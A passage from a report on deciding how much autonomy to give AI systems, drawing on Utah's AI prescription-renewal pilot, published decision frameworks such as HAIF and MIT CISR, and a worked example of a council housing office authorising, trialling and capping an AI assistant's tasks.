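On 20 April, 11 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of the pilot only after it started. They argued that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision, in which a doctor may need to adjust the dose, look for side effects or interactions, and check that the medicine still works. A patient who keeps renewing without such an assessment could stay on an unsuitable treatment for years.

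The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal before it reached a pharmacy, and that several medical professionals had examined the plan before the launch. They also invited the board to review the results and future proposals. This was a good answer on the immediate danger to patients, but it did not address whether the results of the first phase would justify moving to the second. The American College of Physicians urged the board to oppose that move without independently validated evidence of safety.

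In its memo of 6 May, the office accepted part of the board's medical argument. A full health record can reveal failing kidneys or a new pregnancy, while a pharmacy record lists only the medicines dispensed. The office acknowledged that this information matters most for long-term conditions, which are the ones the pilot covers. It defended the pilot by noting that many ordinary renewals also happen without fuller information. Utah pharmacists, for example, can already give some emergency refills without the prescriber's approval. The office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free remote appointment, but let them decline both.

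In the memo, the office also proposed stricter rules for riskier drugs. Before renewing a blood thinner, the system would have to ask about signs of bleeding and have current laboratory results on file. This seems to conflict with the office's statement in the same memo that the list already excluded drugs needing routine laboratory monitoring. The state has since removed two drugs from the list: flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeat, and butalbital, a sedative used in some headache medicines. The office also wanted Doctronic to delete a clause in its terms of service denying liability for malpractice.

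### Scope creep and the October expansion

Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, warned of scope creep in a *JAMA Health Forum* commentary on the pilot. According to TechTarget's summary, she argued that once people have accepted an AI system, its vendor may be able to change it significantly without the scrutiny the original version received.

The agreement guards against one form of this by barring Doctronic from using it to offer a service outside the approved proposal and requiring the office's written approval for any amendment. Changes to the software are less tightly controlled. Doctronic's proposal presents regular updates as an advantage, and the agreement does not require the system to return to the first phase after an update. Adam Oskowitz, the company's other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that Doctronic could "tune the system" to approve more renewals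 where it had been too cautious. With a looser setting, the system might correctly renew the 8.7 cases in every 100 that doctors thought it did not need to escalate. It might also renew some of the 19.3 that it was right to escalate, and the May results cannot show how many.

Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes three more pilots that the state announced on 5 October 2026. August AI will renew existing prescriptions, much as Doctronic does. Expect Fitness will assign diagnosis codes and draft exercise plans for women with pelvic floor conditions. Nolla Health will grade acne from photographs of the face and issue both first prescriptions and renewals. FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* reports that a network of outside evaluators will assess products. According to KPCW's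 *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026), the state also signed agreements with two large health systems so they can test AI tools and report the results.

Diagnosing a condition and choosing a first treatment are new types of task, and we can learn little about them from the results for prescription renewals. Doctronic was still in its first phase after seven months. But the state has not simply extended Doctronic's permission. Each company has its own agreement and must pass through its own phases, so the state is expanding the use of AI by deliberate decisions rather than through scope creep. Doctronic's agreement was due to end in October 2026, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says it must decide whether to continue it.

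Nolla's agreement is also more specific than Doctronic's original one, which listed measures such as agreement with doctors but set no pass marks. In Nolla's first phase, two doctors review every prescription before it goes out. To advance, the system must agree with the reviewing doctors at least 95 per cent of the time and never miss a "hard stop", a condition that requires immediate escalation because the patient should not have the drug. Doctronic would fail the 95 per cent mark if only the first doctor's opinion counted (91 per cent) but pass if either doctor's approval was enough (97 per cent). A pass mark therefore needs a definition of what counts as agreeing with the doctors. The value of the rule on hard stops depends on how many patients have one. If only 20 do, a system that catches all 20 could still miss up to about 14 per cent of hard stops in the long run.

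### Moving forward slowly and back at once

An institution also needs to know when to return a system to closer supervision. In its guidance for applicants, *Regulatory Relief for AI-in-Healthcare Products*, Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy asks companies how they would return to the previous phase if results got worse. In February 2026, Bara published HAIF, a framework for teams that work with AI. Under HAIF, a team increases a system's autonomy slowly, as evidence accumulates, but reduces it immediately, and any team member can trigger the reduction.

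The statistics support this difference, since it takes 250 clean cases to bring the upper bound down to 1.2 per cent, but one gas leak marked as routine can reveal a serious fault. Returning to full review unnecessarily also does less harm than returning to it late. If an officer puts the repairs assistant back under full review without good reason, colleagues lose some hours to extra checks. If the officer has to wait for a monthly meeting, a real fault can affect every request until then. The person handling the cases is often the first to see a problem, and may have no authority to change anything else about the system.

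Immediate demotion would be unworkable if every small mistake triggered it. Suppose the office accepts minor errors in 1 per cent of cases. An assistant with that error rate has a 92 per cent chance of making at least one mistake in 250 cases, so it would rarely get through a trial of that length. Officers who dislike the assistant might also demote it repeatedly, while those who rely on it to clear their queue might be reluctant to demote it. The office could agree on triggers beforehand, such as any dangerous request marked as routine or three wrong deadlines in a week. A manager could then review each demotion within two working days, and the closer supervision would stay in place until the review is finished.

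Bara's thresholds for promotion and demotion are untested, so nobody knows whether they would hold back a good system for too long or leave a bad one running. A team that adopts them should record the reason for each change and adjust the thresholds based on its own results. It also needs enough reviewers to carry out a demotion. If the office has moved its reviewers to other work since the assistant reached the sampling stage, putting every request back under review will leave tenants waiting for repairs.

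## Reaching and recording the decision

Trials can show the housing office how often the assistant makes mistakes, but someone still has to decide which tasks it may do. Several organisations have published procedures for making such decisions. In all of them, the decision depends partly on how much harm a mistake would do, but they differ so much on everything else that they can lead to very different decisions about the same task.

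### What the published procedures ask

The most explicit is Bara's *HAIF* (2026). A team using it rates each task on four points: how well defined the work is (structure), how easily someone can check the result (verifiability), how much harm an error would do (consequence), and how well the AI has done this type of task for this team (demonstrated capability). The team then looks up the autonomy level, or tier, in a matrix:

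| Structure, verifiability, demonstrated capability | Low consequence | Medium consequence | High consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, high, mature | Tier 4 | Tier 3 | Tier 2 |
| High, high, established | Tier 3 | Tier 2 | Tier 2 |
| High, medium, established | Tier 3 | Tier 2 | Tier 1 |
| Medium, medium, established | Tier 2 | Tier 2 | Tier 1 |
| Medium, medium, emerging | Tier 2 | Tier 1 | No AI |
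| Low structure or low verifiability | Tier 1 | Tier 1 | No AI |
| Unproven capability | Tier 1, as a pilot | Tier 1, as a pilot | No AI |

At Tier 1, a person does the work with some help from the AI. At Tier 2, the AI produces the work and a person reviews all of it. At Tier 3, people check a sample of it. At Tier 4, the AI works alone within set limits, while people handle exceptions and occasionally audit its work.

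A system starts as unproven on any type of task it has not done, however capable it is in general. It can earn a better rating only through evidence from lower tiers. Moving from Tier 1 to Tier 2 takes at least three cycles of work (a cycle is often two weeks), with few errors and no critical ones. The next two moves take at least five and eight cycles. Under this rule, the housing assistant is still unproven on all four proposed tasks, despite a good year of answering policy questions. This is a sensible starting point because success at one task does not reliably predict success at another.

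However, the matrix bars an unproven system from high-consequence work, so the system can never gather the evidence it needs to become proven. The office can solve this problem with a silent trial, which it can treat as a low-consequence task because mistakes in the trial affect nobody.

The matrix also has no entry for seven of the 36 possible combinations of ratings (three for structure, three for verifiability and four for capability). One of the seven is a well-defined, easily checked task at which the AI's capability is still emerging. Bara's worked example also departs from the matrix. A team lets AI help write a script that changes live customer data, with high consequences and emerging capability, but the matrix rules AI out for all such tasks that it covers.

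*Designing Decision Rights for AI* (2026), from MIT CISR, a research centre at MIT's business school, sorts decisions on a grid by ambiguity and risk. Ambiguity is how far the data leave the answer open, and risk is how much damage a wrong decision would do. Companies automate routine decisions, which are low on both, and set firm limits on consequential ones, which are clear but risky. They let staff experiment with AI on exploratory decisions, which are ambiguous but safe, and keep people in charge of strategic ones, which are high on both. The grid leaves out evidence that a system can do the task. It also defines high risk by financial, operational or reputational impact, so harm to a tenant might count only if it also affects the council in one of those ways.

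Microsoft's *Decide when Copilot or an agent is the right tool for your work* gives office staff four criteria: how repeatable the task is, what happens if the output is wrong, how easily someone would spot an error, and how much speed matters. Staff then choose between automating the task with human review, leading it themselves with AI support, and doing it without AI. On speed, the guide warns that a task may be too urgent for anyone to review the output, which is a reason to leave it with people.

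Under the UK government's much broader toolkit, teams look for risks in nine categories, including fairness, security, legal compliance and people's ability to contest a result. They score each risk's likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply the two scores. The team then compares each risk with its organisation's risk appetite, meaning how much risk of that kind senior leaders have agreed to accept. The toolkit does not convert the multiplied score into an autonomy level.

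Applying the four procedures to two of the housing office's tasks gives these results:

| Procedure | Refunds under 50 pounds | Sorting repair requests |
|---|---|---|
| HAIF | Tier 1, as a pilot | No AI |
| MIT CISR | Routine, so automate | Ambiguous and risky, so people lead |
| Microsoft | The criteria favour automation with review, but the examples leave approving commitments to people | People lead, because errors are serious and hard to spot |
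| UK government | 5 out of 25: some wrong refunds are almost certain (5), with a negligible loss (1) | 5 out of 25: a death from a missed danger is rare (1) but catastrophic (5) |

A manager who wanted to automate refunds could cite the MIT CISR grid, and a colleague who opposed this could cite HAIF. The disagreement comes mostly from what each procedure omits. Only HAIF requires a record of success at the task before giving the AI more autonomy, and only the UK toolkit covers law in any detail. HAIF, MIT CISR and Microsoft assess one task at a time, so a team relying on them could miss the danger of letting one assistant both write the letter supporting a refund and approve the payment.

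### Which procedures anyone has tested

Bara acknowledges that nobody has tested HAIF in the field. MIT CISR built its grid from about 30 interviews with executives at nine companies, and illustrates it with One NZ, a telecommunications company that was running more than 50 AI agents in early 2026. The interviews show how some large companies divide decisions between people and AI, but not whether those that use the grid make fewer mistakes. Neither Microsoft nor the UK government reports a trial of its procedure.

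The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA)'s *Findings and recommendations* describes a trial of a draft assessment tool by 21 Australian government agencies from September to November 2024. The participating agencies reported 43 assessments, according to the DTA's *Context, data and rationale*. Of these, 22 ended after a short first stage because the risks were low, and 14 went further, but none of those 14 completed every section. Only two of the 43 proposed uses were rated high-risk. In about two-thirds of the 23 survey responses, staff said the tool had helped them identify risks that their existing processes would have missed.

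The Australian pilot was too short to test what happens when an agency changes the scope of a system it has already assessed, as any institution does when it adds a task. The pilot therefore gives some support for assessing a new system, but almost none for reassessing an existing one.

Straatman, Muis and colleagues (2024), in *FRAIA in action*, report on 15 Dutch trials of an assessment of how algorithms affect fundamental rights. Participants who had doubted its value were pleasantly surprised. Some said that they appreciated the different perspectives or that the discussions had produced unexpected insights. The report warns that an organisation may treat the assessment as a box to tick. It adds that a finding of disproportionate harm to people's rights is a reason to change or abandon an algorithm, but that a good result does not mean the organisation should go ahead with it.

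Both pilots relied on volunteers and mainly recorded what participants thought of the process. Neither compared the resulting decisions with those of similar organisations that did not use it. An institution can therefore borrow questions from any of these procedures, but it has no evidence that a particular score or tier leads to good decisions.

### Deciding the four housing-office tasks

The decisions below depend on assumptions about an invented office, so a real one would need to substitute its own figures.

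The office should let the assistant draft replies to complaints, as long as an officer reads every draft and sends the letter. The assistant should see only the repair history for the address concerned. On the earlier assumptions, officers writing unaided make an error in 2 per cent of replies, and the assistant makes one in 4 per cent of drafts. Reviewers must therefore catch at least half of the assistant's errors, or tenants will receive more incorrect replies than before.

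To test this, the office can plant 40 errors in the first month's drafts. If reviewers find 28, the true detection rate is probably between 53 and 83 per cent, which is just good enough because the whole range is above half. Planting 20 errors, as in the earlier example, would not be enough, because the range there started below half. The decision would be different if the office sent only 150 replies a month, since monitoring would then take more time than the assistant saved.

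The office should authorise only a silent trial of the assistant for sorting repairs. Reports of gas or flooding should go to staff during the trial and at every later stage, however well the assistant does. A simple program, separate from the assistant, can pick out any request that mentions gas, carbon monoxide, a strange smell or water coming in. The online form can also ask tenants whether they smell gas. *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (Digital Transformation Agency, 2025) advises Australian government agencies to consider non-AI alternatives. The question on the form is one such alternative, and the office should add it whatever the trial shows because it costs little.

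These safeguards will miss some dangers, such as when a tenant writes only that the boiler "isn't right" or that a light switch feels hot. The assistant therefore still has to sort 300 dangerous requests, from the files of this council and its neighbours, without marking any as routine. If the councils could find only 30 such requests between them, the true miss rate could still be almost 10 per cent after a perfect score, compared with 1 per cent after a perfect score on 300. A live trial would take years to supply the missing requests, so the office should then reject the task.

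The managers asked to let the assistant approve refunds under 50 pounds. The office should authorise the assistant only to prepare refunds, and a finance officer who had no part in the complaint should approve them. The payments system should enforce a limit of 50 pounds per tenant per month, so that nobody can split a larger claim into small payments. It should also cap the monthly total at, say, 2,000 pounds. With that cap, the council knows the most it can lose to wrong payments in a month, even without knowing the assistant's error rate.

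The cap doesn't protect a tenant who is owed 40 pounds and doesn't get it, so the assistant should pass doubtful claims to an officer and never refuse one itself. Before launch, staff should try to make a payment of 51 pounds, two payments of 45 pounds to the same tenant, and a payment without approval. All three attempts must fail. Staff should also run the assistant on old claims, including some that the council rightly rejected, to see whether it prepares payments the council doesn't owe. If the payments system cannot enforce the limits, the office should not give the assistant this task, because the main safeguard would then be an instruction to the assistant.

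The office should refuse to let the assistant rank applicants for housing. A place in the ranking can determine whether a family gets a home, and the law probably requires an officer to have a real part in each decision. The office should ask the council's lawyers what a real part would involve and then work out whether officers have time for it, because a trial of the assistant's accuracy cannot answer either question. If there are 2,000 applicants and an officer needs ten minutes to read each file properly, the reading will take about 333 hours. Officers who have that time can rank the applicants themselves, so the assistant saves little. Without that time, they will in practice be leaving the decision to the assistant.

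Refusing the assistant this task leaves the ranking to officers, who also make mistakes and may treat similar families differently. The office should record this as a reason to check its own rankings. It would let the assistant sort applications if nobody's place depended on the result, for example by sorting anonymised past applications to help the council estimate how many three-bedroom homes it will need.

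### Who should decide

Someone entitled to authorise the task has to sign the decision. In the housing office, the head of housing signs for the three tasks that can go ahead in some form. If a whole committee signs, it is harder to hold one person responsible for the results, but the head of housing should still hear from four others before signing.

The task's owner, such as the repairs manager, knows what the work involves and makes the case for the change. The owner also benefits from any time saved, so may underestimate the risks.

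The people who will review the assistant's work know whether they can check 50 drafts a day. If they say they can't, the plan's review rate is unrealistic. Under HAIF, a team that lacks the time to check the work has to change its plan rather than reduce the checking. The office could adopt this as a rule, so that the owner cannot overrule reviewers on how much they can check. Reviewers may also fear for their jobs or dislike checking, so their views on other questions should count as evidence without giving them a veto.

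Tenants can say which mistakes matter most to them. The office could show a tenants' panel 20 real mistakes from a trial, with personal details removed, and ask which would have caused serious trouble. Officers may regard a wrong appointment time as trivial even if a tenant lost a day's pay waiting at home. A general invitation to comment on AI might produce little, and some of the Dutch organisations questioned what a citizens' panel would add to their assessments. The tenants' panel should include people who write to the council in Polish or need help with forms, because they are more likely to suffer from mistakes and less likely to volunteer.

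The fourth person should have no stake in the saving. An internal auditor or an officer from another department could do this. Straatman and colleagues recommend that an independent person lead the discussion. The UK toolkit suggests that people outside the project carry out the tests, to counter groupthink and the reluctance to abandon something that has already cost money. In the housing office, the fourth person should choose the test cases, count the errors and report the results directly to the head of housing.

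A meeting of five or six people is probably enough for most tasks, with a lawyer or security specialist joining for the points that need one. The Dutch sessions had between three and 20 participants, and in the large ones a few people often led the discussion while others wondered why they were there. But when organisations invited only the people needed to answer the questions, nobody was left to challenge the answers.

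### Advice from the vendor and from the system

The company that sells the assistant knows things the office cannot find out, such as how the system has failed elsewhere and when the next update is due. External developers in the Dutch pilots were particularly useful for explaining how an algorithm worked, but several complained about the time it took and said the client would have to pay for it. An office should therefore raise this before signing a contract.

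A vendor usually gains when a customer uses its product for more tasks, so when it recommends a use, the office learns only that the task may be worth testing. The office should normally follow a vendor's advice against a use, because the vendor gives up possible income by offering it. A promise in the contract, such as 30 days' notice of any change to the model, deserves more weight than a claim in a presentation because the vendor loses something if it breaks the promise.

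Microsoft, which sells Copilot, advises customers to leave budget approvals and legally sensitive letters to people, but the same page of guidance also suggests asking Copilot whether to automate a task and why. Copilot would have to answer from the user's description and whatever documents it can open, without a measure of how often it would be wrong on that office's cases. Given how far models overestimate their own success, its recommendation should not count for or against automating the task. Staff can still use it to list ways a mistake might go unnoticed, then add the plausible ones to the test.

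### The written authorisation

An assessment does not authorise the use of AI, and the Digital Transformation Agency tells agencies on the first page of its guidance not to treat its tool as if it did. The office therefore needs a separate document that states what the assistant may do. Bara advises teams to set up a shared table with five columns: the type of task, its tier, its owner, the evidence, and the date of the last review. The table shows what a team has handed over, but not which records the assistant may open or when it must stop.

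A fuller record for the repair-sorting trial could fit on one page:

| Entry | Repair-sorting trial |
|---|---|
| Task | Mark each new repair request as emergency, urgent or routine, from the tenant's message and photographs. To pass, the assistant must mark none of the 300 dangerous test requests as routine, and must miss no more dangers than officers do. |
| Exclusions | The assistant does not change the queue or contact tenants or contractors. Staff handle all reports of gas or flooding, during this trial and after it. |
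| Data and tools | A read-only copy of new requests and a log for results, through a login that serves only this trial. No access to tenants' files, repair histories, email or payments. |
| Autonomy level | Silent trial. Officers sort every request without seeing the assistant's answers. |
| Review rate | A surveyor checks every disagreement between the assistant and an officer, and 200 random cases where they agree. If the assistant marks a request as an emergency and an officer has marked it as routine, the surveyor looks at it within an hour. |
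| Named owner | Ruth Adeyemi, repairs manager |
| Stopping conditions | An officer sees a result before sorting the request; the login opens any other record; the supplier changes the model; or checks fall three days behind. Any repairs officer can stop the trial. |
| Expiry date | 29 January 2027, after a start on 2 November 2026. The login stops working that day, and any further stage needs a new authorisation. |

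If the council receives 20,000 requests a year, about 5,000 will arrive during the 13 weeks, and only about ten of them will be dangerous. The live trial can therefore show how the assistant handles ordinary requests, but the evidence on dangerous ones has to come mainly from the 300 test cases. If the assistant and the officers disagree on 6 per cent of requests, the surveyor will have 300 disagreements and 200 agreements to check. At five minutes each, that takes about 42 hours, and the owner has to arrange this time before the trial starts.

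The one-hour rule is there because the assistant may notice a danger that an officer has missed. Leaving that warning in a log for the sake of a clean experiment would be indefensible. The surveyor sees the warning only after the officer has sorted the request, so the comparison between the officer and the assistant is still fair.

The expiry date is meant to stop the trial from becoming normal practice simply because nobody ends it. If the login stops working on 29 January, the repairs manager has to ask for more time, and the head of housing will then look at the results. The office should keep a log of changes to the record and the reasons for them, so that a new manager can tell which limits were deliberate.

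The council could also publish the record. Central government must follow a UK standard for documenting and publishing the algorithmic tools used in decisions (National Audit Office, 2026). A council is not part of central government, but its tenants have the same interest in knowing which system handles their requests and whom to ask about it.

### Will staff follow the process, and can they trust the scores?

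One objection is that busy staff will avoid a slow process. An officer with a backlog can paste repair requests into the assistant today, while a proposal may wait weeks for an answer. The Australian pilot gives some support to this worry. Legal teams usually needed at least several weeks to give advice, and one assessment involved more than 20 people and took over 20 working days. Bara writes in the paper that some teams will ignore HAIF under pressure.

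The time spent on the process should depend on what is at stake. If eight people meet for five hours, the standard length of the Dutch assessments, they use 40 hours of staff time. Using AI to draft complaint replies could save that much time in under two weeks, based on the earlier estimate of a net gain of 97 hours a month. A task that saves two hours a month would take 20 months to do the same, so it needs a shorter process. Most of the low-risk assessments in Australia seem to have taken less than five working days, and Bara estimates that HAIF adds about 45 minutes of work per two-week cycle for a small team.

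A shorter approval process works only if staff do not use it for risky tasks. The Digital Transformation Agency suspects that some agencies in its pilot rated uses as low-risk because they did not understand the risks of AI. The housing office can make this less likely by asking factual questions instead of using ratings. Will the assistant open personal files, move money, affect someone's place in a queue, or send anything that nobody has read? If every answer is no, the owner and one colleague from outside the team can approve the task within two days. Otherwise, the task needs the full process, and the head of housing should still promise a decision date.

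This will not stop everyone, because an officer can copy a request into the assistant by hand without a new login. The office may find out only by sampling what staff ask the system to do. When it finds such a use, it should ask why the officer needed it before considering discipline, because the answer may point to a task worth proposing.

The second objection, that scoring grids make rough guesses look like measurements, has good evidence behind it. In the Australian pilot, the risk assessment was named as a difficult part in 43 per cent of survey responses, and the agency found that its instructions made subjective or inconsistent ratings more likely. One problem was that staff had to guess how well safeguards would work, because they were rating each risk as it would be with the safeguards in place. In the revised tool, staff first rate each risk as it stands before any new safeguards.

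The UK scale has a different weakness. Any likelihood below 5 per cent scores 1, so risks of 1 in 25 and 1 in 10,000 get the same score, though the first is 400 times as likely. Multiplying likelihood by impact then lets a terrible result get a low score if it is unlikely, which is why small refunds and fatal repairs both scored 5. The toolkit's impact table gives thresholds for lost money, delays and complaints but not for injury, so a team sorting repairs would have to write its own injury thresholds.

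Without the grids, the underlying guesses would be no better and would be harder for anyone else to question. The office can use the grids to check that it has asked about each kind of risk, and keep the arithmetic out of the decision. It can also set conditions that no total can outweigh. One NZ's leaders, for example, decided that the company could never get a price wrong for a customer, and used that condition to decide which customer interactions needed a person. The housing office's equivalent is that gas and flooding always go to staff.

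Two people should score each risk separately before they compare scores. If the repairs manager gives a missed gas leak a likelihood of 1 and a surveyor gives it a 3, averaging the two would hide the disagreement. Discussing it may reveal that the surveyor knows tenants in the older blocks often describe a gas smell as "drains", and the office can then add such requests to the test.
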